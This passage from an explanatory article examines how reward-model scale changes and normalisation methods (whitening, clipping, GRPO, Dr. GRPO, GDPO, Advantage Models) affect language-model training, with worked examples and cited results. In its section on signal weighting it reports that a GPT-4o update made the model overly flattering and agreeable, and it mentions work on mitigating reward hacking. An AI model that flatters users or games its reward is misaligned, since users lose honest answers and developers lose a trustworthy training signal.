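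Differences in scale could have caused the reversal, because the spread of the edited models' scores differed by up to 1.56 times. So Wang and colleagues adjusted every reward model to start with the same spread as the control, then repeated the experiment on three of the policies. The forecast again matched the early order, this time perfectly, but the later order still reversed (−0.60), so the initial differences in scale had not caused the reversal.

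Measuring the effect of scale itself would require reward models that rank responses identically and differ only in spread. The reward models in this experiment had equal spreads and different preferences, and the experiment switched between them once rather than over several rounds. It rules out scale as the cause of one effect but doesn't show what a change of scale would do. The researchers did treat scale as a possible distortion in another test, where they cancelled a set of runs before looking at the results because one reward model's scores had 1.35 times the spread of the other's.

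### Earlier failures with other explanations

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues showed in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that a reward model can work well for the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new one. They used simulated preferences to teach a robot to run, froze the reward model, and then used it to train a new policy. The more training the original policy had between rounds of data collection, the better it ran and the worse the new policy did.

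The researchers suggest that a well-trained policy produced mostly good running, so the reward model's training data had few examples of the clumsy movements a new policy starts with. In a second task, an agent had to stay inside one of two rooms, and the reward model sometimes gave high scores to places that were rare in its training data. Averaging five reward models fixed that problem. Both explanations concern gaps in the data, and neither experiment changed only the reward model's scale.

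Meta's *Llama 2* report says that the model's third RLHF version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. The developers had trained it only on responses from the second version, and they report that the problem went away in later versions, after they brought back the best responses from all previous rounds. This suggests that the choice of data caused the forgetting. At that stage, they were training the model to imitate the highest-scoring of several responses, so a uniform change in the reward scale would not have changed which responses it learned from.

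### Changing the weight of one signal

When developers add several rewards together, enlarging one of them changes its weight relative to the others. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 3 on the main signal and 0 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 1 and 3. If user ratings count for half as much as the main signal, the honest reply scores higher, with 3 against 2.5. If they count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, with 4 against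 3. Unlike a uniform change of scale, this changes the ranking. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and said that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed. The account describes a change in the signals' relative weight and does not report that the scale of any signal had drifted.

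## Which normalisations do language-model trainers use, and what do they cost?

Widely used training programs include a step that puts every reward model's scores on a standard scale, so a model cannot weaken a learned behaviour just because its scores lie closer together. The usual methods correct for a change that affects every score alike, but they can also turn meaningless differences between responses into large updates. None of them helps if a program compares new scores for some responses with old scores for others.

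### Standardising scores before the policy learns

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their reward predictor's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread. Some later language-model systems instead shifted the scores so that a set of human-written reference texts averaged zero. This gives each new reward model the same zero point but does not change its spread.

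Whitening, as language-model trainers use the word, corrects both by standardising the scores over a batch of responses. Suppose half the responses admit ignorance and score 4, and the other half guess and score 0. The whitened rewards are +1 and −1. They stay the same if a new reward model halves the scores, so the KL penalty keeps its strength relative to the rewards.

But the standard deviation of a batch's rewards also depends on how the policy responds. Once 98% of the responses admit ignorance, the standard deviation under the first reward model falls to 0.56, and the gap between the two whitened rewards grows from 2 to 7.1. The penalty then counts for much less, even though the reward model and β are the same. Developers can avoid this by measuring the mean and standard deviation once per reward model, on a fixed set of responses.

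Whitening also subtracts the same mean from the scores for every kind of prompt. In *Stabilizing RLHF Through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) found that their reward model's scores for programming and question answering had clearly different distributions, though they expected similar ones. When a batch mixes two such kinds of prompt, whitening can give a poor answer to one kind a positive score and a good answer to the other a negative score.

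Reward clipping caps scores at fixed upper and lower limits, which protects training from extreme values but does not correct the scale. With limits of −5 and 5, scores of 3 and 4 pass unchanged. If the next reward model doubles them to 6 and 8, both become 5 and the difference between the two responses is lost. If it halves them to 1.5 and 2, clipping does not change them.

Sigmoid shaping bounds the reward smoothly. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a version that scores several reference responses to the same prompt and sets the reward to the average of σ(r − r_ref). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that people would prefer the new response to a reference. An offset common to all the scores for a prompt cancels, but a change of scale cancels only partly. If an admission scores 4 while a guess and the reference both score 0, the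 shaped rewards are 0.98 and 0.5. Halving the scores lowers the admission's reward to 0.88, so the gap shrinks by about a fifth instead of a half. For small gaps, where the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, halving the scores still roughly halves the difference in reward.

### Comparing responses within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) standardises scores separately for each prompt. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for language models, credits the method to a 2024 paper on a model called DeepSeekMath. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the advantage of response i is

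A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The program needs no second network to estimate the value of a prompt, because the other responses supply the baseline. This table shows the advantages for groups of three, with and without the division:

| Scores in the group | GRPO advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 2, 0, −2 |
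| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| 2.01, 2, 1.99 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 0.01, 0, −0.01 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 (the first response has a new score, the others old ones) | 0, 1.22, −1.22 | 0, 1, −1 |

The first two rows show why GRPO is a good defence against scale drift. If the reward model's scores are all divided by four, the advantages stay the same. As Lambert notes, the standard version also puts the KL penalty in the training loss rather than the reward, so normalising the rewards does not rescale the penalty. The balance between reward and penalty therefore stays the same when the reward model's scale changes. The baseline cannot be out of date either, because it is computed from the same group of responses.

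### Tiny differences and ties

The third row of the table shows that a reward difference of 0.01 moves the policy as far as a difference of 2, even though the smaller difference may be only noise in the reward model. Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it is typically too small to help here.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, work out when dividing by a group's standard deviation matters. They trained language models to recommend films, books and music, using requests on Reddit and the suggestions people posted in reply. The model wrote a group of eight lists for each request. If an item scores 1 when anyone suggested it and 0 otherwise, the division does little harm, because the standard deviations of groups with unequal scores vary only by a factor of 1.51. If an item scores the share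 of people who suggested it, the division can make a single vote out of 40 count as much as a unanimous 40.

One of their runs with such fractional rewards broke down, and the policy's divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. With list length controlled, a different model trained as well on fractional rewards as on 0-or-1 rewards, so the fortyfold effect is a worst case. Li and colleagues also compared dividing by the group's spread with dividing by the whole batch's, while grading each list against one person's suggestions. The results differed by no more than about 1.2 percentage points in all ten combinations of model and dataset, and dividing by the group's spread did better in six. The choice seems to matter little when rewards are 0 or 1.

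Even with such rewards, the division changes how much each prompt counts. In a group with seven right answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65 and each right answer 0.38. In an evenly split group, every advantage is +1 or −1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that the formula puts the most weight on prompts that are almost decided, which is true of the single odd response but not of the group as a whole. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), if a fraction p of the responses are correct and the group is large, the total update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) with the division and to p(1 − p) without it. Both are largest at p = 0.5. At seven right out of eight, the update is 66% of its maximum with the division and 44% without, so the division gives lopsided prompts more relative weight, but still less than evenly split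 ones.

The same paper shows that GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p, averaged over prompts, instead of the success rate p itself. A gain of one percentage point on a prompt with a 95% success rate therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as the same gain on a prompt at 50%.

The policy learns nothing from a group of tied responses, as the fourth row of the table shows. In 55% of the film comparisons that Li and colleagues examined, all eight lists tied when the program graded them against one person's suggestions. Grading against everyone's suggestions reduced this to 12%. Ties protect an established behaviour when praise weakens. If every response to a prompt admits ignorance and the scores all fall from 4 to 1, the advantages stay at zero. Ties also preserve bad behaviour, because the advantages are zero when all eight responses are equally bad.

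Ties on the main reward also let minor rewards determine the update. Suppose three answers to a mathematics problem are all wrong and differ only in a small brevity bonus of 0.1, 0.05 and 0. GRPO gives them advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so it strongly reinforces the shortest wrong answer despite its small bonus. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem and uses 0-or-1 rewards where possible to avoid it.

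An extreme score has the opposite effect on the rest of its group. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, an NVIDIA report on language models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) penalised responses that mixed languages by giving them the lowest score in the batch minus 10. If three normal responses score 3, 2 and 1, the response that scores 1 has an advantage of −1.22. Adding a fourth response that scores −10 raises that advantage to +0.38, so training now makes the response that scored 1 more likely. The policy learns strongly to avoid mixing languages, but for that prompt it learns little about which of the normal responses is best.

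### Two scales in one group

The last row of the table shows the language-model counterpart of TAMER's mistake. The first response is the best and used to score 4. A new reward model with a smaller scale gives it 1, while the other two keep their old scores of 2 and 0. GRPO then favours the second response, and removing the division does not help. This problem should be rare in ordinary GRPO, because the program generates and scores each group together. It could arise if a program reuses stored responses with their old scores, or if developers replace a judge partway through a group. Rescoring the whole group with one reward model fixes the problem.

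A deliberate adjustment to individual scores can also change the order within a group. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeGrep*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to find the files that a programming agent needs in order to fix a bug. The model searches by making tool calls, up to eight at a time. In the first version, the program multiplied the reward for finding the right files by

1 / max(1, c/4)

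where c is the average number of tool calls per turn. A multiplier would cancel in GRPO if it were the same for every attempt in a group, but this one depends on each attempt's own calls. Suppose one attempt earns 0.8 with eight calls per turn, and another earns 0.6 with four. The multiplier halves the first reward to 0.4 and leaves the second at 0.6, which reverses their advantages.

In the second version, the program computed the advantages from the unscaled rewards and then multiplied each by √(min(c/4, 1)). A positive multiplier at that stage can shrink an advantage but cannot change its sign. After about 900 steps, the policy's divergence from the reference model was 0.09, compared with 0.31 for the first version. The agent that used the model's results saved 7% of its tokens on the bugs it fixed, up from 0.6% with the first version.

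Chen and colleagues conclude that an efficiency signal belongs in the advantage and not in the reward. However, their first version reduces the reward for attempts with many calls, while the second reduces the update for attempts with few. The improvement may come partly from that change and not only from moving the multiplier. Reversing the order of two attempts is also not necessarily a mistake if the developers prefer a search with fewer calls to a slightly better one. A small divergence is not always best either. A third version, which stopped rewarding the model for naming line numbers, had a divergence of 0.15 and saved 19% of the tokens.

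### Dropping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Dropping the division removes the extra weight on lopsided prompts and prevents tiny differences in reward from causing large updates. Dr. GRPO also changes the averaging over the words of a response, because the old method diluted the penalty for long wrong answers.

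Dropping the division also makes the advantages depend on the scale of the scores again. In the table, dividing the scores by four then divides the advantages by four, so a smaller scale lets the KL penalty weaken learned behaviour. The argument for dropping the division is therefore strongest when a program checks answers and gives 1 or 0, since that scale cannot drift. It is weaker for a learned reward model, particularly if developers retrain that model between rounds.

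The division can also change where training ends up. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per prompt, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. The paper studies rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. In one case with groups of four, the predicted balance between two answers was 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division settled at 0.695. With such rewards, adding or removing the division changes the goal of training as well as the size of its steps.

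### Normalising several rewards separately

Developers often combine rewards for different qualities, such as correctness and format. They usually add these rewards up and apply GRPO to the total. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to turn music into programs, explains that the reward with the largest spread can then dominate, whatever weights the developers intended.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order of these steps. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, works as follows:

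1. Standardise each reward separately within the group.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
3. Standardise the totals over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

In the earlier example, the honest reply scored higher on the main signal and the flattering one scored higher on user ratings. Doubling the weight of the ratings made the flattering reply win, and doubling their scale would do the same. Under GDPO, the honest reply gets +1 from the main signal and −1 from the ratings, and the flattering reply gets the reverse. If the ratings have a weight of one half, the totals before the last step are +0.5 for the honest reply and −0.5 for the flattering one, and doubling the scale of the ratings doesn't change them. GDPO has the same drawback as GRPO, but for each reward separately, so ratings that differed by only 0.01 would count just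 as much.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calling, where a model has to call external programs correctly and in the right format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. These are the averages of five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average accuracy | Responses in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
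| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model did not learn the format at all. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the format reward could differ by at most 1 within a group, while the correctness reward could differ by 6. When responses tie on correctness, the division enlarges the remaining format difference to full size. This amplification makes GRPO vulnerable to noise, but it may have helped here because the developers cared about the small difference.

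In a second test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model received rewards for answering mathematics problems correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, it solved 29.8% of problems from AIME, a hard American competition, compared with 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of its answers that exceeded the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO.

Even with separate normalisation, the weights may not work as intended. For a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, because keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Other developers have adopted GDPO, for instance to train a search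 agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

### Watching for one dimension to take over

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to a single reward model that compares responses along several learned dimensions. They used three, which they describe as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. They standardise the scores on each dimension within the group before combining them.

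They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had another language model compare its responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, adjusting for length. Standardising each dimension separately gave a win rate of 56.5%, compared with 52.3% when all three shared one mean and one spread. The responses were also shorter, averaging 1,600 tokens rather than 2,104. Ordinary GRPO with a standard reward model reached 41.9%. Separate normalisation therefore accounts for about four of the fifteen points gained, and most of the rest seems to come from having several dimensions.

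The program also includes a drift controller, which tracks each dimension's share of the total variation in scores and measures how far the shares have moved from their starting values. If this drift exceeds 0.2, the controller reduces the weight of the dimensions that have grown and strengthens the KL penalty. With the controller, the win rate was 56.5% after both three and five passes through the training data. Without it, the win rate fell from 52.8% after three passes to 47.8% after five.

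The reported drift makes the three-pass result hard to interpret. Without the controller, drift was only 0.11 at the end of the run, below the level at which the controller acts, yet the run with a controller threshold of 0.4 did 2.8 points better. Unless drift rose sharply and fell again during the run, neither controller had anything to correct, and some of the difference may be chance. After two passes, the run without the controller was ahead by two points.

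Umer and colleagues kept the reward model frozen throughout, mainly because retraining it would change the scale the controller uses to measure drift. If developers replaced the reward model between rounds, the new one might spread its scores differently across the dimensions, and the controller could misclassify this as a fault in the policy. The developers would need to record new starting values in each round.

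### Does normalising keep training stable?

The *Nemotron-Cascade* report gives a direct test of adding a bounded reward to GRPO. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to train a policy of the same size until training collapsed, and reported the best version from before the collapse. Reward shaping here means standardising the scores in each group and then applying tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. ArenaHard is a set of difficult user requests on which a language model judges the responses:

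| Training method | Step of the best version | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over all tokens in the batch | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Loss averaged within each response first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, with reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Shaping therefore accounts for 400 of the 600 extra steps. It raised the ordinary score by about two points, but the score adjusted for style fell slightly, so the longer training may have improved the responses' style more than their content.

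GRPO already standardises each group, so only the tanh is new. In a group with seven scores from 0 to 6 and an outlier of 50, the outlier's standardised score is 2.63, which tanh reduces to 0.99. If GRPO then standardises the shaped rewards again, the outlier returns to 2.58, but the gap between the best and worst of the other seven nearly doubles, from 0.38 to 0.73. In that case, shaping would help mainly by giving differences among the other seven scores more influence.

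With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, the extra techniques did not help. The policy scored 90.0 on ArenaHard with shaping, a KL penalty and the averaging within responses, and 91.0 without them. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA recommend using the techniques only when training shows signs of instability. The two tests used different policies, so the size of the reward model may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

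Peng and colleagues had tried to deal with score spread and forgetting together in 2023, before GRPO. Subtracting a moving average had not kept their training stable, so they changed the reward model itself. Their Advantage Model predicts how much better a response is than the current policy's expected response to that prompt. Its loss for a preferred response with score a₁ and a rejected one with score a₂ is

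−log σ(a₁ − a₂) − log σ(m − a₁) − log σ(m + a₂)

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two discourage scores above m for preferred responses and below −m for rejected ones, where m is 2.5. An ordinary reward model can keep widening the gap between two responses if the same one is always preferred. With the added terms, if the model can adjust both scores freely, the loss is lowest at scores of m/3 and −m/3, a gap of about 1.7. Successive reward models trained with the same m should therefore have more similar scales, though Peng and colleagues did not test this over several rounds.

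Their second technique, Selective Rehearsal, groups the training prompts by topic and keeps the highest-scoring responses in each group. The program then trains the policy to imitate these responses while reinforcement learning continues. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each trained policy with the model before RLHF, including on 1,704 examples chosen to reveal forgetting:

| Reward used in training | Wins on the forgetting set | Losses | Ties |
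|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 16.9% | 29.3% | 53.8% |
| Advantage Model | 9.7% | 8.4% | 81.9% |
| Advantage Model with Selective Rehearsal | 10.3% | 8.0% | 81.8% |

Nearly all of the reduction in losses came from the Advantage Model, and rehearsal added only half a point. But wins fell too, which suggests that the policy changed less on these examples. Bounded scores would have that effect, because they make the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. This cannot be the whole explanation, since on the main test set wins rose from 12.7% to 14.9% and losses fell from 12.6% to 10.4%, while the share of ties hardly changed. A control with the ordinary scores shrunk to the same range would have separated the effect of scale from that of the new loss function.

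### What each method corrects

The table below assumes the new reward model ranks responses in the same order as the old one. Partial relabelling means that some of the responses being compared have new scores and the rest have old ones.

| Method | Change of scale | Change of zero point | Partial relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the mean of reference texts to zero | No | Yes, if the shift is the same for every prompt | No |
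| Whitening over a batch | Yes | Yes, if the shift is the same for every prompt | No |
| Clipping | No | No | No |
| Sigmoid shaping against reference responses | Partly, when gaps are large | Yes, if the new model also scores the references | No |
| GRPO, with or without tanh | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dr. GRPO | No | Yes | No |
| GDPO | Yes, for each reward separately | Yes, for each reward separately | No |
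| Advantage Model | Partly, through the bounds | Partly, through the bounds | No |
| Scoring all stored responses again with the new model | No | No | Yes |
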